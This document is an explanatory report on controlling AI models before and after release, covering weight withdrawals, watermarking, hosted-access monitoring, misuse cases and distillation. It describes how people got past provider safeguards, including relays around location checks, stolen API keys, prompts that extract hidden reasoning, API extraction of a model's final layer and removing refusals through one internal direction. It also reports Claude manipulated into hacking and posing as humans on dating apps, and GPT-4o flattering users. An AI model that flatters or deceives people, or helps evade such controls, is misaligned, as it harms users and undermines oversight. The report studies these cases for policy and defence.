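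Taken at face value, filtering did well in *Deep Ignorance* and poorly in K3.1 Pro. One explanation is that biology and hacking depend on different kinds of knowledge. Thinking Machines points out that much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them without those documents. Hacking depends much more on understanding how programs behave, which a model also needs to write and repair them. A model can also test an exploit by running it and learn from its mistakes without a laboratory.

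Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering a whole scientific or engineering domain out of the training data builds a more durable safeguard than filtering out a niche topic. The effects of filtering out simple tendencies, such as toxic language, do not last well either. This makes hacking ability especially difficult to filter out. A developer could probably do without most of the literature on biological threats, although its model would be less useful to people working on vaccines. Removing everything that helps a model understand software would ruin it as a programming assistant, and Moonshot was advertising K3.1 Pro largely on its coding scores. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as attacking and defending computers.

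Subject matter may not fully explain the difference, because the two projects also filtered at different stages. O'Brien and colleagues removed the text before pretraining, so their models never learned from it. Moonshot started from K3 and filtered only the later training data, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining remained. The tests also differed, because O'Brien and colleagues had their models answer questions about biology, which falls short of carrying out an attack, while Moonshot's test required working exploits.

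Casper and colleagues report a failure in biology, where Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and suspect that success depends on details of how developers filter. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to find it, so outsiders can't yet tell which details matter. Thinking Machines adds that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning. If so, a filter that worked on one generation of models might not work on the next, even in biology.

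## Attempts to take released weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

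Developers have tried to withdraw released weights, and "withdrawal" can mean three things. A developer can delete its own copy. It can get large hosting sites, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, to delete other people's copies. Or people can stop using the model, which is the only outcome that amounts to revocation.

### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the inference code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that one user asked Meta to add it to LLaMA's GitHub page.

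The link was to a torrent, which lets people send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove several copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, a repository with a script that downloaded the weights from a mirror. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, under the rule it later used for Claude Code. This removed a convenient way to download the weights, but the mirror and the torrent were not on GitHub.

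By then people could also run LLaMA easily on their own computers with llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov had released on 10 March. In June US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the model's "unrestrained availability" and asked what Meta had done to prevent abuse.

### WizardLM-2, April 2024

Unlike Meta, which had never meant to make LLaMA's weights public, Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM-2 deliberately, on 15 April 2024. They released two versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to their announcement, *Introducing WizardLM-2*. The licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files. The larger version had 141 billion parameters.

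Microsoft deleted both within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised the next day for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks a model for abusive and hateful output. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a news report in which an employee explained that a Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication.

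Several people had already downloaded the weights, and they re-uploaded them to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Eleven days after the release, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, by the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024), listed some of the copies and warned that they might differ from the originals. Deleting the official files had made this harder to check, so people who still wanted the model had to trust that strangers had not altered it.

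OctoAI, a hosting company that had just begun offering the larger version, kept it running and had a testing firm, Vijil, do the kind of test Microsoft had missed. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports a score of 98.33 out of 100 for the model, against 89.46 for Mixtral 8x22B, the open-weight model Microsoft had fine-tuned to make it. WizardLM-2 did worse than Mixtral only on a set of 50 adversarial prompts, where it passed 96% and Mixtral passed all 50. The result suggests that the withdrawal corrected a missed procedure and did little to prevent harm, though OctoAI was selling access to the model and Microsoft's board might have tested for other harms. Mixtral was also still available, so even recalling every copy of WizardLM-2 would have removed only what Microsoft's fine-tuning had added.

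Copies of the model are still available, although its maker withdrew it on the first day. In July 2026, 27 months after the deletion, Hugging Face showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month for a single re-upload, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. People can also pay to use the model without running it themselves. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), a listing on a marketplace for hosted models, still showed a price of $0.62 per million tokens in October 2026. In May of that year, two years after its release, the model ranked 240th in weekly use on OpenRouter.

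### VibeVoice, August and September 2025

Microsoft's next withdrawal followed actual misuse. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. The model had two versions, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. About ten days later Microsoft took the project down after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe these uses, though it warns about impersonation and fraud in the documentation.

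When the page returned on 5 September without the code, Microsoft (2025) explained that it had disabled the repository until it was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", a condition it could not meet because other people already had the files. In the current notice on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page, Microsoft instead writes that it has removed the speech-generation code. Microsoft still links to the smaller version's weights there, while a copy of its documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the larger version as disabled.

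Volunteers had backed up the code on 4 September. After Microsoft withdrew its version, they added support for fine-tuning, which lets users adapt the model to a new voice. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* mirror combines the withdrawn weights with the volunteers' code. The studio's software downloads both automatically, so its users don't need to search for a copy or even know that Microsoft removed the original.

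Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which permits copying. The uploader of another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, relies on that licence and invites any rights holder who disagrees to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. Meta, by contrast, had based its notices on the claim that nobody had permission to distribute LLaMA.

| | LLaMA | WizardLM-2 | VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the weights became public | Leak, 3 March 2023 | Official release, 15 April 2024 | Official release, 25 August 2025 |
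| Time before the first removal effort | 3 days | A few hours | About 10 days |
| Official copy | Never public | Removed | Code and larger model removed; smaller model's weights still linked |
| Copies on large platforms | Some removed after notices | Still on Hugging Face in July 2026 | Larger model still on Hugging Face in August 2026 |
| Use | Continued | Continued | Continued |

WizardLM-2 was public for the shortest time, but copies of it survived as well as copies of the other models. Microsoft had announced it as a rival to the best hosted models, and people downloaded it immediately.

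### How much delisting reduces casual use

Removing a model from the main sites may still deter people who are only curious. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites GitHub's argument that most files posted publicly online stay obscure. On this view, weights become widely available when people can find and share them on popular platforms, so those platforms have some influence over how far a model spreads.

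That influence is weaker for a well-known model. OctoAI describes a surge of interest in WizardLM-2 after its withdrawal, as Reddit users sought out a model they presumed to be toxic. Download counts can't show how much a withdrawal reduced use overall, because they omit torrents and people who looked for the model and gave up, and they include repeated and automated downloads. Withdrawal probably reduces use most for obscure models whose users have an adequate alternative, and least among people who want the model for what it can do.

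Hosts can act without a request from the developer. In 2022 Hugging Face first restricted and then disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an extremist section of 4chan. A host could also block re-uploads by comparing each file's hash with those of the withdrawn files. This would catch exact copies, but converting or compressing a model changes the hash. VibeVoice's larger version already circulates in converted forms, including Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which was prepared for a popular software library.

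### Large models are easier to reach

NTIA notes that takedown requests are more likely to affect large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, the larger WizardLM-2 needs about 338 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, which takes five H100 chips. Hyperstack's price for five is $10 an hour, so occasional users are likely to go through a hosting company. A developer or regulator could try to persuade the few companies hosting the model to take it down.

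For VibeVoice's larger version, there is no such company to contact. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, a compressed copy, needed at most 13.3 GB of memory in a quick test on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card for home computers. It produced 52 seconds of speech in about nine seconds. Anyone with such a card can run the downloaded copy offline, where neither Hugging Face nor a cloud provider can interfere.

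Compression reduces the hardware that larger models need. WizardLM-2 would fit on two H100s if stored at 4 bits per weight. Kimi K3 needs far more H100s even in that format, so data-centre companies would have more influence over its use.

A hosting company's options depend on the service it sells. A company that sells access to a model by the token can monitor requests, close an account or drop the model. A cloud company that rents out chips knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it may not know which model they are running. It can still check customers' identities and act on reports of abuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats such checks by hosts and distribution platforms as the main controls left after release. Staff of Z.ai, which publishes open weights, helped write it.

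The companies hosting a model must also be willing to restrict its use. OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, and had a plausible reason, since its own test had found little wrong. Hosts in another country may be even harder to persuade. So even for very large models, the number of companies that could restrict use matters less than whether nearly all of them would agree to do so.

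### Tracing copies and their descendants

A developer that can't recall its weights can still try to trace them. It might want to warn people who built products on a flawed model, ask a host to remove a dangerous variant, or show which model someone used in a crime. This requires recognising the model after others have renamed and changed it.

Watermarking is one way to try to regain some control over released weights. Some watermarks depend on the program that chooses each word, which leaves a detectable pattern in the text, but anyone running an open-weight model can replace that program. A more durable watermark has to be in the weights themselves. The developer can train the model to behave in a distinctive way that others are unlikely to notice, or add a faint pattern of noise across its weights.

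Ordinary changes to a model can make current watermarks undetectable. Casper and colleagues report that some designs resist many attempts at removal but remain vulnerable to distillation or to several kinds of tampering at once. No standard benchmark compares how well watermarks survive realistic sequences of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning, so developers can't choose a watermark by a single reliability figure.

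Ancestry tests don't need a watermark. Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights close to their original values, and a statistical test can use such similarities to judge whether two models came from separate training runs. Testing one pair takes little computing, so a developer looking only for descendants of its own model could compare it with each new upload to Hugging Face, without mapping the whole site. Even thousands of uploads a day seem manageable.

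A test's accuracy would then matter more than how much computing it needs. If a test wrongly matched a hypothetical 1% of unrelated models, it would produce 10,000 false matches in a million uploads. Tests that compare weights also struggle to recognise a distilled model, which can have a different architecture from the one it imitates. A newer method that examines a model's behaviour instead of its weights may help. None of these tests can find a model that someone keeps on a private machine unless its output appears elsewhere.

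Few developers seem to use such methods. Casper and colleagues reviewed documentation from ten language-model developers and from the developers of several image and video generators often used for deepfakes. None mentioned tracing or watermarking their models for safety. Some may do it without saying so, since publishing the details of a watermark could help people remove it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also suggests looking for indirect signs of misuse. A developer can examine the variants that people share publicly, exchange warnings with other companies, and study how people abuse comparable hosted models. If criminals keep asking hosted models to write a certain kind of scam, some are probably asking open-weight models too. A developer can learn from this roughly what kinds of misuse to expect, but not how much is happening.

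### Offering something better

A developer can also draw users away from an old model by publishing a better one. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with versions fine-tuned for chat and a licence that allowed many commercial uses. Meta didn't do this to recall LLaMA, but businesses then had little reason to build products on the leaked weights, which they had no permission to use commercially. The release of Llama 2 probably did more to reduce use of those weights than the takedown notices had.

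Replacing a released model works best when users want the new version's improvements. A version that is only safer may attract cautious businesses, but someone using the old model for fraud has no reason to switch. In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model, designed to respond quickly, that produces about ten minutes of speech instead of 90. Microsoft did not present it as a substitute for the withdrawn model, and people who want long recordings still have a reason to use mirrors of the withdrawn model.

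### Leaks and weight security

The same difficulties arise if weights leak from a developer that meant to keep them closed. Closing accounts or shutting down the service cuts off access only if nobody else has a copy, so a developer that withholds weights also needs a plan to protect them. The largest version of LLaMA takes up about 130 GB at 16 bits per weight. At one gigabit per second, someone could copy it in under 20 minutes, which leaves little time to notice and intervene.

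Sharing weights with approved outsiders makes them harder to protect, because the developer depends on every recipient's honesty and security. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), criticised Meta's vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal. Better vetting would help, but the number of recipients matters too. If each recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 recipients and about 63% with 1,000.

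A developer could put a different watermark in each recipient's copy of the weights, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. That might deter a careless or disgruntled researcher, but it would not bring the weights back, and a careful leaker could try to remove the watermark first.

Encryption could in principle make a stolen copy useless. In one design, the weights run only on particular secure chips, after an authorised step unlocks them. Another uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. The developer would distribute an encrypted model, but only the developer could encrypt requests to it, so it could end access by refusing to do so. Casper and colleagues report that existing homomorphic systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Locking a model to secure chips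 avoids the need to calculate with encrypted data, but it requires specialised hardware that many users and smaller developers don't have.

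## Hosted access: monitoring, blocking and withdrawal

A developer that wants to stop its weights spreading usually keeps the only copy and offers hosted access, which is simpler than encrypting the weights. Shevlane calls this structured access. A trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. Publishing the weights gives away both, whereas hosting gives users the tool without the information they would need to rebuild it. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

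Some controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build these into the model or into the procedure for getting access. To prevent the model's use for medical diagnosis, for instance, the developer could remove medical text from the training data or refuse access to customers who want to diagnose patients. Other controls stop users from modifying or reproducing the model, since a user who could do either could make a version without the restrictions.

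OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models through hosted access from 2020. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. If a company promised a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, then let it answer others without telling OpenAI, OpenAI could in theory notice, because every prompt passed through its machines.

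### The path of a request

Providers differ in the details, but a request to a well-guarded model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Account check. The provider looks at the customer's payment method, location and network address, and may ask for proof of identity.
2. Input filter. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise one kind of content, reads the request and can block it.
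3. Model. The model answers, or refuses because of its training.
4. Output filter. A classifier reads the answer, which can reveal a harmful purpose that the request concealed.
5. Logging. The provider stores the exchange for a time, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which it keeps nothing.
6. Review. Software searches for patterns across many exchanges and accounts, and investigators examine the suspicious ones.
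7. Ban. The provider closes the account and any others it can link to the same people, and may warn other companies or the authorities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that tested most of these steps. In May 2026 someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades immunity. The biological classifier blocked the request. Such work can support vaccine research and the applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the research at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

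The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through relays in the United States, which got around the location check, and used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and other AI companies.

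The classifier had stopped the most dangerous request, but the operator regained access within days of the ban. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, which it had changed to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the operator presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later write-ups of the virus research.

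### What providers detect, and how late

Nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of misuse they catch, and even the companies can't count what they failed to notice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures for the scale of misuse. The companies' published cases show what monitoring can do, but they are the most notable ones, so they aren't a representative sample.

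Monitoring works best against operations that need the model for a long time before they do any damage. A model provider may see someone writing propaganda posts that a social media company would usually see only once they were circulating. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a single account, which it linked to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted little attention. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. The sites might have failed anyway, since most of the propaganda in Anthropic's report drew few real readers.

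Hacking leaves a provider less time to intervene. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in mid-September 2025. The group had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations, according to Fortune (2025). Over a month in spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14.

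The activist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's programs, and so paid for none of it. A stolen key lets an attacker pass the account check and records the activity under the customer's name. The activist also switched between keys so that the requests blended in with their owners' normal traffic. In a separate case, members of a criminal group used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own, so a hosted model's security depends partly on how carefully thousands of customers protect their keys.

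Some misuse cannot be detected from any single exchange. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. In two weeks, over 4,700 fake profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled, because the instructions read like ordinary role-play. The role-play was deceptive because the apps promised that everyone on them was human, and a filter that checks one message at a time could not detect that promise.

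Providers also rely on outside tips. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A tip from an organisation that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In both cases the provider was already handling the operation's requests but needed outside information to identify it.

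### Moving to a weaker or less guarded model

Blocking can reduce the help people get even when they stay on the platform. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which were among the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The estimate is the company's own, but it is consistent with what the models could do.

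By design, the filters allow other worrying work. One researcher used Claude to collect and redesign animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The same process could produce paralysing agents. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of mass harm, and no filter can identify a scientist's intentions from a technical question about a new molecule. Anthropic concluded that only vetted users should have access to advanced biological abilities.

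People blocked by one provider can also switch to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, which may look harmless, and a ban removes only one of the attacker's tools. If another of those tools is an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine, nobody can block their access to it. The companies therefore exchange warnings, but a warning helps only if the next provider can recognise the same people under new names.

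### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

Hosting also lets a provider correct a fault for everyone at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, flatter its users. OpenAI says it changed the model's standing instructions two days later as a quick remedy, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything and could not opt out.

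The same central control had allowed the faulty update to reach ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users within days. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, although some of its testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company later attributed part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers.

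A rollback can't undo advice people have already received. It also depends on someone noticing the fault, which was easy here because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the model. A subtler fault, such as slightly worse medical advice, could remain for months before anyone asked for the old version back.

### Four interfaces to the same model

"API access" can mean different things, depending on which features the provider offers. Each additional feature has legitimate uses but also reduces the provider's control over the model.

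| The interface offers | An honest user gains | Someone else could use it to | The provider can respond by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers | Collect training examples for another model | Limiting requests and looking for bulk collection |
| Token probabilities | A measure of the model's confidence | Get more information from each answer, and work out facts about the model's design | Returning fewer probabilities, or none |
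| Visible reasoning | A way to check how the model reached an answer | Collect worked solutions that teach another model to reason | Showing a summary |
| Fine-tuning | A model adapted to a particular job | Train away refusals | Checking the training examples and testing the result |

Fine-tuning through an API lets customers modify a model without the provider giving up control. The customer uploads examples, and the provider does the training and keeps the new weights. Shevlane suggests that the provider could vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds.

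Token probabilities turned out to reveal more than providers had expected. A language model ends its calculation with an internal list of numbers, say *h* of them, and converts these into a score for every token it knows. It does this by multiplying them by a fixed table of weights:

*scores = W × internal numbers*

*W* has one row for each token, often 50,000 or more, but only *h* columns. The resulting lists of scores can therefore differ in at most *h* independent ways, whatever the requests. Someone who collects more than *h* lists can count these ways to learn *h*, the width of the model. With more algebra, they can recover *W* itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

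In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used API requests to recover the final layer of Ada and Babbage, two small models that OpenAI was selling access to. This cost less than $20 and showed that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000 in requests. The API returned probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, so they used a feature that let customers raise a chosen token's score to get the rest.

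Carlini's team warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI, for example, restricted the combined use of the two features that the attack relied on. The attack had recovered only one layer, which can't generate text by itself, and the team knew of no practical way to extend it to deeper layers. The changes also made some research harder, because researchers had been using detailed probabilities to study how models behave.

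### Distillation: copying abilities through answers

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can transfer much of the stronger model's capability, though it can't recover the weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is disputed.

A small set of model outputs can be enough to help train another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A single busy customer might request 5,000 answers in ordinary work.

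Copying a wide range of abilities takes far more exchanges. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a September report, it accused seven Chinese companies of the same practice, some for the second time. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot.

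Shevlane suggested quotas to limit this kind of copying. The figures in the September report show why quotas have not been enough. The last column is a simple average per account, and some accounts were probably busier than others.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
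| Moonshot, customer requests relayed over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit low enough to stop an account making six or 13 requests a day would make the service useless to ordinary customers. Anthropic instead looks for patterns the accounts share, such as payment methods, timing and thousands of prompts with the same structure.

Many of the accounts came from resellers known as "transfer stations", which give people in China access to models not sold there. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Some companies did not need accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller through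 a shell company, apparently to collect customers' exchanges.

Other American companies report the same problem. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

### Hiding the reasoning

The distillers particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer, because a model learns more from an answer with its reasoning than from the answer alone. Anthropic now shows a summary of the reasoning and passes the full version along in coded form. One laboratory responded by trying more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to make Claude reveal the full reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn the coded version back into text.

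Anthropic has since tightened the system again, and some evidence suggests that such safeguards can deter a determined company. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect hacking solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai stopped using it for this purpose. Z.ai then collected solutions from another American company's best model and graded them with an older Claude model, because it judged that these models had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that later turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of that ability came from distillation.

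Distillation can therefore turn a hosted model's abilities into weights that anyone can download, without the refusals and filters around the original. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects, because general reasoning helps with nearly everything. If this holds more widely, a provider can't prevent such gains just by filtering dangerous topics out of its answers.

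### The American advisory and the Chinese response

In September 2026 three American agencies took up the accusation in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew of it. They report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the open-weight Kimi K3.

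The agencies did not publish the underlying evidence, and some details are hard to reconcile. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so not every entry involves getting around a provider's controls.

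Anthropic gives more detail, including numbers of accounts and descriptions of methods. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the findings to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Several companies and Chinese researchers' own papers support the broad claim that large-scale distillation took place. It is much less certain how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

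AsiaOne reports that American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. One American official considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

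Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict it in their terms. A distilled model doesn't acquire everything its teacher model can do, and training it still takes advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could be left waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

The American agencies advise providers to look for suspicious patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. Altering answers is the most troubling of these measures because a provider may never find out that it has given an honest customer worse answers by mistake. If it blocked that customer instead, it would probably hear about it.

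### What users give up

A provider can only monitor requests that it can read, and the distillation cases show that these may include sensitive data from people who don't know they are using its model. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, but Moonshot had been passing their requests to Claude without, as far as Anthropic knows, telling them. Anthropic, an American company, therefore ended up examining their data. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records of a single person's movements, and an engineer working for a state-owned company had exposed internal code and live passwords.

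Shevlane thinks providers can monitor use in ways that protect privacy. Under the existing compromise, a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider keeps no record of use. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such an agreement, and so did the platform that served the virologists.

Users also depend on the provider's decisions. A company can raise its prices, change its rules or refuse to serve a whole country, and a government can intervene, as when an order took two hosted models offline in June 2026. Providers also routinely retire old versions. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. After researchers protested, it kept the model available to them. Without the original model, nobody can repeat an experiment exactly. But retiring an old version can improve safety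 if its safeguards are weaker than those of its successors.

Hosted access also makes outside scrutiny harder. Anyone can test a hosted model's outputs, but only people with the weights can examine the calculations that produce them. Shevlane proposes that researchers send the provider a program for analysing the model, which the provider would run before returning the results. Approved researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to pass on anything that would help someone rebuild the model. The provider would still decide who gets access under either arrangement. Showing users only a summary of a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it also gives honest researchers less information.

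### Who decides

The broadest objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in a few companies, which profit from selling access and may not be accountable to anyone for their decisions. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children. They could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access.

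Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model spreads power. People who download the weights can use the model freely, but they gain no say in how anyone else uses it. Making a technology widely available also doesn't always help the weak most. Handcuffs are easy to obtain, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't simply decide to use workplace surveillance software on the boss. A provider might even protect people from the powerful by refusing access to a government that wanted to use AI for repression.

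These replies are more convincing as objections to the idea that openness is automatically democratic than as answers to an individual user. Someone whom a provider has wrongly banned, or who lives in a country it does not serve, lacks the freedom that a download would give. The reply about regulation describes what governments could do, but in most of the cases above Anthropic wrote the rules, investigated the breaches and imposed the penalties. Much of what outsiders know about the cases also comes from Anthropic.

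One of Shevlane's proposals would separate these roles. A central organisation would host models from many developers, decide who could use each ability, and monitor compliance. It would also help university laboratories, many of which can't afford to run a secure service and would otherwise have to choose between publishing their weights and sharing nothing. But the organisation would hold many models' weights in one place, so a single theft could release them all.

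## Staged, gated and vetted release

A developer has options between an API open to any paying customer and a file anyone can download. It can let a few organisations use a model before the public does, or reserve some abilities for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can also let researchers work on the weights but not take a copy.

### What each arrangement gives away

| Arrangement | What the recipient can do | What the releaser still sees | Whether access can end |
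|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Query a model before the public can, often with fewer blocks | Requests and answers, if it keeps them | Yes, though recipients keep what they learned |
| Finished outputs only | Receive a software fix or a security alert, without prompting the model | Everything the model does, if it keeps records | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own data | The training data, the altered model and its use | Yes |
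| Research access to internals | Examine the calculations behind an answer | The experiments, if they run on its machines | Only if the researchers have no copy |
| Weights on request | Run and change the model in private | Who asked, and for what stated purpose | Only if recipients delete their copies |
| Secure environment | Run their own code on a model they can't download | The code, and whatever leaves | Yes, apart from results already taken out |

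Hosted fine-tuning can give users much of the freedom they would have with downloaded weights. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets users supply their own data, training loop and loss function, while the provider keeps the weights and can revoke their access. Thinking Machines accepts that fine-tuning permits worse misuse than ordinary requests do, but considers offering it less risky than releasing the weights.

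People who study safeguards often need access to a model's internals. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by working directly on open weights. One group found that it could disable refusals by removing a single direction from the model's internal calculations. Thinking Machines wants vetted safety researchers to have this kind of access before a model's weights are public.

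Releasing weights on request, as DeepMind did for AlphaFold 3, leaves the developer with the least control, because the developer can't see what approved applicants do with the weights, and the files may leak, as LLaMA's did.

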